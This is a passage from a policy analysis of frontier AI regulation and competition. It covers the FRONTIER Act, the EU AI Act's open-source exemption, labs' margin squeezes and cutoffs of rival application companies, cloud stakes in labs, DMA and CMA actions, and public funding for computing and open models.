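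The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of 90 days. Because the bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to others, the small lab could probably obey a suspension by taking down its download page, though existing copies would keep running.

Officials could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, which is a weakness unrelated to openness. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a developer could match the small lab's model after eight months with 10²⁶ operations. The bill covers only models that use more than that amount, so it would not apply to the new model.

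As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan announced a revision that would set minimum federal requirements and leave stricter state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she had not released the full text. The bill has stayed in committee since July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January.

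Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, argues that inconsistent state laws cost small businesses the most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a reasonable objection to fifty different laws, but a weaker one to a few similar laws.

A federal floor that lets states set stricter rules is a particular worry for open developers. If one large state required developers to withdraw dangerous models, a closed lab could switch off its service there, but an open lab can't keep downloaded weights out of a single state. That state's rule could therefore end open publication throughout the country. A federal law that overrode stricter state rules would prevent this, but it would also stop states from acting when Congress failed to.

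Pre-emption might not protect open developers from lawsuits either, since the FRONTIER Act preserves generally applicable laws. In March, the White House proposed that states should not penalise AI developers when other people use their products unlawfully (Los Angeles Times, *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*, 2026). That would solve much of small labs' liability problem, but it might also protect careless labs.

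### Europe's open-source exemption

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives open-source developers a limited exemption. Developers of general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

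The exemption from documentation ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. This threshold is a tenth of the American one, and the small lab's model exceeds it by a factor of 20. The lab would have to evaluate its model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It could try to persuade the European Commission that its model is not dangerous. Unlike officials under the FRONTIER Act, the Commission can lower the threshold as well as raise it. It can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk.

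The Commission's July 2025 guidelines also exclude licences that limit commercial use or require large users to get separate permission. Ergo's restrictions on companies that resell it would therefore probably disqualify it. Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only after using more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The university could use thousands of times more computing than it needs and stay below that level.

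These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could start fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 would mainly delay the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

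The Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. An open developer can't fully comply with such a request. The Commission might accept that the small lab had done all it could by ending distribution, but the Act doesn't guarantee this. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is 3 percent of the large lab's revenue but more than a third of the small lab's.

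### Whom to exempt

Exemptions from safety rules protect newcomers, who have the least money for lawyers and tests. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research. A rule that made it too expensive to publish American models could do similar damage. But an exemption for open models leaves them untested, even though nobody can recall them after release.

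Lawmakers could exempt models that are open, that come from small developers, or that prove less capable in tests. In the table below, the near-frontier models and the biology model are assumed to be capable enough to need a full test.

| Model | Exempt open models | Exempt small companies | Exempt less capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-frontier open model from a giant company | Untested | Tested | Tested |
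| Near-frontier open model from a small lab | Untested | Untested | Tested |
| Dangerous closed biology model from a start-up | Tested | Untested | Tested |
| Weak closed model from a large lab | Tested | Tested | Exempt after a brief check |

An exemption for open models also rewards a company for publishing a risky model instead of keeping it closed, because publishing would let it avoid the test. The leading labs would lose too much income to do this, but a chipmaker or a cloud company might lose very little.

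Company size is easy to check and works well when spending is a good guide to danger, but it becomes less reliable as training gets cheaper. Measured capability is closest to the actual risk, and Mishcon de Reya considers a rule based on it easier to justify in law than one based on openness. But someone has to test a model to find out whether it is exempt. If a quick screening cost $50,000 and one model in ten then needed the full $5 million test, checking 100 models would cost $55 million, compared with $500 million to give them all the full test.

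Even a capability rule should require open models to pass with a larger safety margin than closed ones. If a closed model becomes more dangerous after it passes, regulators can restrict it, but they can only retest an open one to learn how serious the problem is. The larger margin would keep some useful models private, so testers should have to show that the danger they fear is plausible.

Supporters of open models can accept much of this. AI Frontiers opposes most restrictions but would, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release. Developers would share the findings with government institutes and record why they decided to publish. Amodei would also let the government block a release that posed an unacceptable risk. So both sides can agree on testing but still disagree about who should make the final decision on a release.

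### Does testing favour the largest labs?

Sacks accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, which implies that it wants safety rules that only rich labs can easily follow. Kahn reports Amodei's reply that he tries to slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage.

The laws that Anthropic has supported are mostly consistent with what Amodei says. According to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a threshold of $500 million in revenue, applied to companies that have trained a frontier model, would cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, all of them established companies. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent tests every six months and let the state sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions, Axios reports. The provisions would burden Anthropic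 too, though it could comply more easily than most companies.

Amodei's federal proposal gives smaller companies less protection. It would require outside tests of every model above a computing threshold, and its main elements don't include an exemption based on revenue. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could bring on the other dangers sooner. The exemption Anthropic wants for weaker models would help the university but not the small lab, whose model limits what the large lab can charge. Amodei is right that his proposals spare most small companies, but the rules would still apply to those that compete most directly with Anthropic.

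In the example, the small lab can survive the cost of testing, but failing the test is a much greater threat because the lab can't add filters to make its model pass. This disadvantage would exist even if the test were free and Anthropic had no say in it. It comes from a real difference in risk, so it isn't by itself evidence of capture. It would become unfair if regulators set the pass mark higher than the danger justified.

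Sacks also predicts long queues for approval. If every developer waited 60 days, the gaps between competitors would stay the same. But a small lab would suffer if officials dealt with the large labs first, or if Chinese developers could publish without waiting.

Who controls the tests matters more than what they cost. Mishcon de Reya supports exempting smaller developers but thinks AI labs should not set the thresholds alone. Amodei would let either a government agency or authorised private organisations do the testing, with safeguards against political favouritism. The FRONTIER Act would require private assessors to prove their independence from the AI industry. But each very large developer would still hire its own assessor, and an assessor that wants to keep a customer has a reason to be lenient. The government could reduce this problem by assigning the assessors.

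The August framework, written by the administration that Sacks advises, is the best evidence that safety reviews can favour incumbents. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House had still not published it on 10 September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for its release. Officials had shown it to large companies but generally not to smaller and open-source developers. Open models are exempt for now, but a small lab that expects to lose its exemption can't prepare for rules it hasn't seen. Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models to pass, but they could still publish who has to take the test, how long it lasts and how to appeal.

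## Competition law, access to computing and public funding

A small lab whose model passes every safety test may still fail because it can't rent enough chips or because a larger company controls access to its customers. Competition law can open up that access and make cloud providers treat labs more fairly, but it doesn't give labs the money for chips. Governments could pay for some of the chips, though they have so far offered much less than the leading labs spend.

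### How a lab can squeeze its own customers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell tokens to companies whose applications compete with their own. The maker of the coding tool Cursor, for example, buys access to Claude from Anthropic, which aims its own tool, Claude Code, at the same programmers.

A lab in this position can use its prices against a rival. Suppose it charges $40 per million output tokens, of which $20 pays for inference, and a typical programmer uses five million tokens a month. An independent coding tool pays the lab $200 for those tokens, while supplying them through its own tool costs the lab $100. If the lab charges programmers $150 a month, it makes $50 on each, and the independent tool loses at least $50 if it matches the price. Economists call this a margin squeeze. Anthropic sells its models more cheaply through Claude Code, and has tightened its controls to stop outside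 tools from imitating Claude Code to get the discount, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic blocks xAI from using Claude, deepening rivalry in the AI race*. The discount alone doesn't prove a squeeze, because many subscribers use less than they pay for.

Worse service is harder to detect than a higher price. When chips are short, a lab can answer requests from its own application first. It can also limit how many requests a rival may send each minute, or how much text the model will process at once for that rival. The rival's customers notice only that its product has become slow or loses track of earlier text.

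The lab can also delay a rival's access to a new model or refuse to supply it. In late August 2026, two weeks after Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to the tool. *Access Revoked* reports that OpenAI proposed 12 November as the cutoff date and said Cursor would not get future models, including Astra. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service, and cited Musk's admission in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's models to generate training data. But SpaceX is also a competitor, and Musk had taken OpenAI to trial that year in a $150 billion lawsuit, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Cut off AI Models For Spacex-Owned Cursor* (2026). An outsider can't easily tell which of these reasons was decisive in the cutoff.

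Anthropic has cut off competitors too. In June 2025 it restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to its models, amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. It withdrew OpenAI's access two months later and blocked xAI in January 2026. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models to "build a competing product or service", as International Business Times' *OpenAI vs. Claude* reports. This clause covers more customers every time Anthropic launches a product. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap is starting to look a lot like* reports that Anthropic asked the design companies Figma and Canva to be launch partners for Claude Design, then added features shortly before release that made it compete with them, and Figma withdrew.

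### When discrimination pays

A lab that treats a rival badly may win some of the rival's users, but it may also lose the rival as a customer. Suppose a lab earns $10 a month from each user of its own application and $4, through token sales, from each user of a rival's. The rival has 100,000 users. If the lab slows the rival's service, 10,000 of them switch to the lab's application, which brings in an extra $60,000 a month. The other 90,000 still bring the lab $360,000 a month, but it loses all of that if the rival moves to another supplier. Slowing the service is profitable only if the chance that the rival moves is below one in six.

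Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, builds a mathematical model of this choice, published in April. One lab supplies the AI model and runs an application of its own. Several identical rivals run competing applications and can get the AI model only from that lab. The lab sets the price of access and the quality of service for itself and for the rivals, who then decide whether to enter the market. Finally, the companies choose how much to invest in their applications and what to charge, and consumers pick one. The lab gives its own application better service when

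α × m × S × [(1 − S) + s] > (p × ρ × η) ÷ q

The left side is the gain from drawing customers to the lab's application. It rises with α, the share of an application's quality that depends on the lab's service, and with m, the lab's profit margin on its own application. S is the market share of the lab's application and s is each rival's. The right side is the access-fee income the lab risks losing by driving rivals away. Here p is the price of access, ρ is the probability that a rival enters, η measures how strongly entry responds to the quality of service, and q is the quality the rivals receive.

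The condition explains a common worry about labs that move into applications. As a lab earns more from its own products and less from access fees, it has more reason to treat outside developers badly. It may also treat them well at first and worse later, once they have built their products around its model and leaving would be expensive.

Besanson then applies the model to four companies. He estimates the gap in quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.27 for Google, 0.20 for OpenAI and 0.02 for Anthropic's consumer business. He gives no figure for Anthropic's coding business but recommends watching it. He notes there was no public evidence that Anthropic favoured Claude Code. Microsoft could favour its partner OpenAI, but has instead added Claude to its Copilot products.

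Besanson chose several of the inputs for these figures by judgement and describes the results as a comparison of risks. The figures also don't follow from the formula. With the values he gives for Google, including 20 rivals, the gap can't exceed about 0.05, whatever Google's market share. OpenAI's gap can't reach 0.20 even with a single rival. Besanson says the ranking depends heavily on how many other products a company controls, but the formula for the gap doesn't include that number. His account of the incentive is still sound, but a regulator should not use his figures to decide which companies to regulate.

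The assumption of a single supplier matters even more. Besanson defends it by arguing that an application built around one model's features may be unable to switch, even in a market with several labs. He accepts that software for routing requests between models weakens this argument. Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of its users' traffic, and Anthropic promised Cursor more computing for Claude on the day OpenAI announced the cutoff, so OpenAI had limited power over Cursor. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell coding agents, so a tool that leaves one of them for another still depends on a competitor. A company that only hosts open models does not have this conflict of interest.

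Besanson treats restricted models separately, arguing that a lab can profit from withholding its best model from rivals for as long as it chooses, because competition among ordinary models doesn't reduce that advantage. His example is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered at the time to only about a dozen partners. But the release of GLM-5.3 four months later showed that another developer can end such an advantage by publishing a similar model.

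### What each remedy would fix

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Case against exclusionary conduct | A dominant company shuts out a rival | Any excluded company that survives until the verdict |
| Limits on clouds' stakes in labs | A cloud favours a lab it partly owns | New frontier labs and hosts of open models |
| Equal treatment by labs | A lab gives its own application better service | Application companies only |
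| Equal treatment by clouds | A cloud gives its own AI business better access to chips | New frontier labs and hosts of open models |
| Portable user data | Customers can't take their records elsewhere | Application companies, and labs or hosts seeking customers |
| Separation of businesses | A lab profits when its customers' products get worse | Mainly application companies |

None of these remedies does much for researchers, who mostly need weights and computing.

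A case against exclusionary conduct is the most flexible remedy, because a court can look at what one company did and why. But proving a margin squeeze is difficult in the United States. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that a company with no antitrust duty to supply its rivals doesn't break the law just by leaving them too little room for profit. European courts treat a margin squeeze as an abuse in its own right, but only when the company is dominant. With three strong labs, it may be hard to show that any one of them is dominant.

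A duty of equal treatment applies without proof of past harm. Besanson proposes that regulated labs give outside developers roughly the same service as their own applications. Labs would also have to offer similar customers fair terms and record how their assistants choose between the lab's tools and other companies'. Inspectors could check the quality of service by sending identical requests through a lab's own application and its API at the same time of day. They would repeat the test over several months, because a temporary shortage of chips looks much like discrimination. When developers complained in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had become worse, some suspected that Anthropic had moved chips to Mythos. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately, and nobody outside the company had the measurements to settle the question.

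An equal-treatment rule also has to allow exceptions for safety. Besanson would let a lab restrict a dangerous model if it published its reasons, gave access to everyone with a comparable legitimate need and set out the conditions for wider release. He thinks Project Glasswing met these requirements in April. A lab should also be able to cut off a customer that copies its model. To prevent abuse of that exception, the rule could require the lab to show its evidence to a regulator within days and apply the same standard to customers that don't compete with it. OpenAI's dispute with SpaceX would be a good test of such a rule.

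A duty of equal treatment could weaken open development. If the law made closed suppliers more reliable, fewer companies would pay for an open model as insurance.

Portability helps when a customer wants to leave but can't take its records with it. In the earlier example of a company changing agents, a $500,000 move took two and a half years to pay off. If a standard format cut the cost to $100,000, the move would pay off in six months. The format would have to cover the agent's instructions and working notes as well as the customer's files. Even then, instructions written for one model may not work well with another.

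Separation would forbid a lab that sells tokens from selling applications. It would remove the incentive to discriminate, so inspectors would no longer have to measure response times. It would also stop labs from developing a model and a product together, which is part of what makes tools like Claude Code good. Besanson considers it a last resort. A separated lab could still overcharge everyone, because separation would not address a lack of competing models.

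### Clouds that own part of a lab

Cloud companies supply, invest in and compete with the leading labs. An FTC staff report of 17 January 2025 examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had received rights to equity or a share of revenue and, in some cases, consultation or exclusivity rights. The labs had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their partner's cloud.

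The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get chips and engineers, make it more expensive for a lab to change cloud provider, and give the cloud company sensitive information about the lab that competitors lacked. The staff didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law.

Some of the exclusivity has since ended. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 through three large clouds, and Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. But a company that owns parts of several competitors has less reason to want them to compete hard. If Google owned 15 percent of Anthropic, for example, every $100 of profit Google took from Anthropic would cost Google $15 as a shareholder.

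A complete ban on cloud companies investing in AI labs would hurt new labs, which often have nobody else to ask for billions of dollars' worth of computing. Regulators could instead allow the investments but forbid the most harmful terms, such as exclusivity, access to a lab's plans, or a requirement to spend the money on the investor's cloud. Cloud companies might then invest less, because guaranteed cloud sales are part of what they are paying for.

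### Rules before the harm or cases after it

Narechania and Sitaraman argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that rules set in advance will probably work better than antitrust cases. They point out that the supply chain's basic structure is fairly stable, even though the technology changes quickly. Waiting also gives large companies time to gain economic and political power, which makes strong regulation less likely. They would use tools that governments have long applied to networks and utilities, including structural separation, duties to serve everyone on equal terms, price controls and rules that make companies' systems work together.

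Antitrust cases are slow, which is a strong argument for their approach. Besanson estimates that a case takes five to ten years. If labs replace their models every six months, a seven-year case spans 14 generations of models, and an excluded start-up will have closed long before the verdict. The European Commission and the US Justice Department spent more than a decade trying to restrain Google in search, with little success.

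The main objection is that rules may freeze a market that is still changing. Regulators who wrote rules for the model market in 2023 would have aimed them at OpenAI. Besanson reports that Anthropic's share of businesses' use of model APIs rose from about 12 percent that year to 32 percent by April 2026, ahead of OpenAI's 25 percent. Detailed rules can also prevent useful experiments. If labs had to give every customer exactly the same speed, they could not sell a slower service at a lower price, and they would gain less from building faster systems. Besanson therefore recommends tolerating small differences, though his suggested limit of 10 to 15 percent is a judgement and not a result of his model.

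The objection is much weaker for clouds. The three companies that led the cloud market when Narechania and Sitaraman wrote still lead it, and customers find it hard to leave them. Governments have good reason to set rules for clouds now. For labs, governments could begin by requiring records of service quality and reasons for cutting off customers, and add stricter duties if the records showed discrimination.

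### What regulators had done by December 2026

The FTC was investigating Microsoft in 2026 over AI and other practices. As of February, it had recently sent legal demands for information to at least six of Microsoft's competitors. It asked about licensing and Microsoft's bundling of AI with other software, Sophia reports in *FTC ramps up scrutiny of Microsoft over AI, cloud practices*. News Ghana's *US Regulators Intensify Microsoft Antitrust Probe Over Cloud Practices* reports that the FTC had also asked Microsoft whether its investment in OpenAI led it to drop AI projects of its own. The FTC had made no final decision at that point. Its newer investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic concerns risks to consumers, not the labs' partnerships with cloud providers (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

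The European Union has gone furthest with rules set in advance. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) places duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses need in order to reach their customers. On 16 July the European Commission ordered Google to give competing AI services the same access to features of Android phones that its own Gemini has. The order also requires Google to share search data with other search engines (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026). Sweezy (2026), in *EU Orders Google To Open Android To ChatGPT And Other AI Rivals*, counts 11 Android features that Google must open. But Google keeps some control because it will run a certification scheme for five features. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises the scheme for returning discretion to the company that the order is meant to restrain.

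The Commission also plans to bring Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds under the DMA. In June it took the preliminary view that both were gatekeepers, partly because their AI tools and partnerships had become a "decisive factor" for companies choosing a cloud, according to the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* reports that the two companies hold 55 percent of the European market. At the end of November, people familiar with the matter expected a final decision within weeks. Existing DMA duties limit self-preferencing and require portable data, and CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reports that the clouds will face further conditions.

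Amazon replies that the market is already competitive and that European rules overlap. Microsoft complains that regulators are ignoring Google's growing cloud business. The two companies would have six months to comply after a decision, so customers would see few changes before the middle of 2027. President Trump, who objects to the DMA, also opposes the plan. The Business Times' *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny* lists DMA fines so far of €500 million for Apple, €200 million for Meta and €890 million for Google.

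Britain has relied more on negotiation. Its competition regulator, the CMA, reported in October that Amazon and Microsoft had abolished data transfer fees for customers changing cloud provider and had begun connecting their data centres with competitors'. These steps were voluntary, and the CMA said more needed to be done. It also proposed to give Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would let the CMA impose rules on the company. One question is whether other AI suppliers can compete fairly with Copilot. The consultation has closed, and the final decision is due by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026). In ITPro's *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator*, a technology trade association complained that there was still no timetable for action after several inquiries into cloud computing and software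 licensing.

The European and British measures cover cloud services, phones and office software. They could help an AI company reach customers or switch cloud providers, but none of them governs how Anthropic or OpenAI treats a company like Cursor.

### Who can pay for the computing

A start-up with a legal right to rent chips on equal terms still has to be able to afford them. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, renting 100,000 chips for 90 days costs $432 million. That covers one long training run, but not failed experiments, researchers' salaries or the next model. Equal terms may keep the start-up from paying more than its competitors, but they don't increase the supply of chips during a shortage.

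Governments can use public money in several ways, and each helps different people.

| Public measure | New frontier lab | Host of open models | Researcher | Application company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data centre | Only with a large share for months | Only if commercial use is allowed | Yes | A little |
| Paid access to closed models | No | No | Yes, but without the weights | No |
| Government purchasing | Some income | Yes | No | Yes, if it sells to government |
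| Government-funded open model | Something to build on, but also a competitor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Existing public computing is mostly for research. Isambard-AI, a £225 million British supercomputer that opened in 2025, has 5,448 advanced chips, while the initial training of a leading model can use tens or hundreds of thousands. In 2023 the task force that planned a national AI research resource for the United States estimated that it would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year for all the country's researchers. Systems of this size can be used to examine an open model, retrain it or test a new training method on a small scale, which is what most researchers need.

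Europe's planned "gigafactories" are much bigger. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told EU leaders in November that Europe planned seven of these computing centres for about €30 billion, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua. That is a little over €4 billion each. All seven would cost about a twentieth of the $665 billion that the four largest cloud companies were forecast to invest in 2026. Von der Leyen put the cost of Europe's wider goal of technological sovereignty at €500 billion or more.

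A gigafactory's value depends on who gets to use it. If a centre with 100,000 chips divided them equally among 1,000 teams, each would have 100, enough for useful research but far too few to train a frontier model. If one lab received half the chips for three months, it might train a strong model, but the other 999 teams would have to share the rest. Officials will be tempted to spread the chips widely, because that disappoints fewer people. A public centre meant to produce a frontier model would need to reserve most of its computing time for that from the start. It would also probably buy its chips from Nvidia, so Europe would still depend on American suppliers and export rules.

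Paying for researchers to use closed models is much cheaper. At $40 per million output tokens, $1 million buys 25 billion tokens. But researchers still could not examine the weights, and the lab could change or withdraw the model halfway through an experiment. A government could attach conditions to its own contracts with the lab, such as guaranteed access to old versions and permission to publish critical results.

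Governments also buy AI for their own offices. They could require suppliers to let them export their data, or choose software that works with more than one model. Such contracts would help the companies that host open models more than those that develop them. If a government spent $200 million a year with hosts, and the hosts paid developers 10 percent, the developers would receive $20 million a year, or 1 percent of the cost of the $2 billion model in the ten-firm example.

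The government could do more with a larger promise, such as $2 billion for an open model that passes published tests by a certain date. Donors have used a similar arrangement to encourage companies to supply pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries. Taxpayers would pay nothing if nobody succeeded, but a start-up would still have to borrow the money for training, so established companies would have the best chance of winning.

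### Government-funded models and an "Airbus for AI"

A government can solve the free-rider problem of a private consortium because it can tax everyone who benefits. Swiss public universities built an open model, Apertus, on a public supercomputer. They published its weights, data and training methods in 2025, which makes it more open than most commercial releases. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth of the threshold in California's law. Apertus is useful for research and for public services that need to know how a model was made, but it doesn't limit what the frontier labs can charge for difficult work.

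American public funding has been small too. In 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised the non-profit institute Ai2 $152 million over five years for open models, about half of it from the government. The total is less than the cost of developing one leading system.

Supporters of an "Airbus for AI" want several countries to pool their money, as Garicano and Saa-Requejo suggest for middle-sized countries. France and West Germany founded Airbus in 1970 because no European aircraft maker could compete with the Americans on its own, and Spain and Britain joined later. Governments lent money to develop new aircraft, and the company repaid the loans from sales. In 2003, Airbus delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time.

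Airbus had 33 years to catch up, and an airline may fly the same model of aircraft for decades, but an AI model can lose its lead within months. Airbus could also build wings in Britain and assemble aircraft in France, whereas the decisions in a training run have to fit together. A project that gave every member country its own laboratory and share of the work would suffer from the lack of focus that Lambert fears in a private consortium.

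The comparison is more favourable if the aim is to stay about a year behind the frontier. If training costs halve every eight months, a model that costs $10 billion today would cost about $3.5 billion to match in a year. That is less than Europe plans to spend on one gigafactory, although the figure excludes salaries and research. A model a year behind the frontier would not help a bank that needs the best available defence against hackers, but it would give hosts something to sell, researchers something to study and application companies a fallback that no foreign government could switch off.

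Funding would have to continue, because a model that is a year behind at release is two years behind a year later. Airbus eventually earned income from aircraft sales, but an open model that anyone can download may never generate any. The member countries would therefore need to agree at the start on several years of funding, and on who may stop a release if the model fails its safety tests. If any one government could block publication, the others would again depend on a foreign decision.
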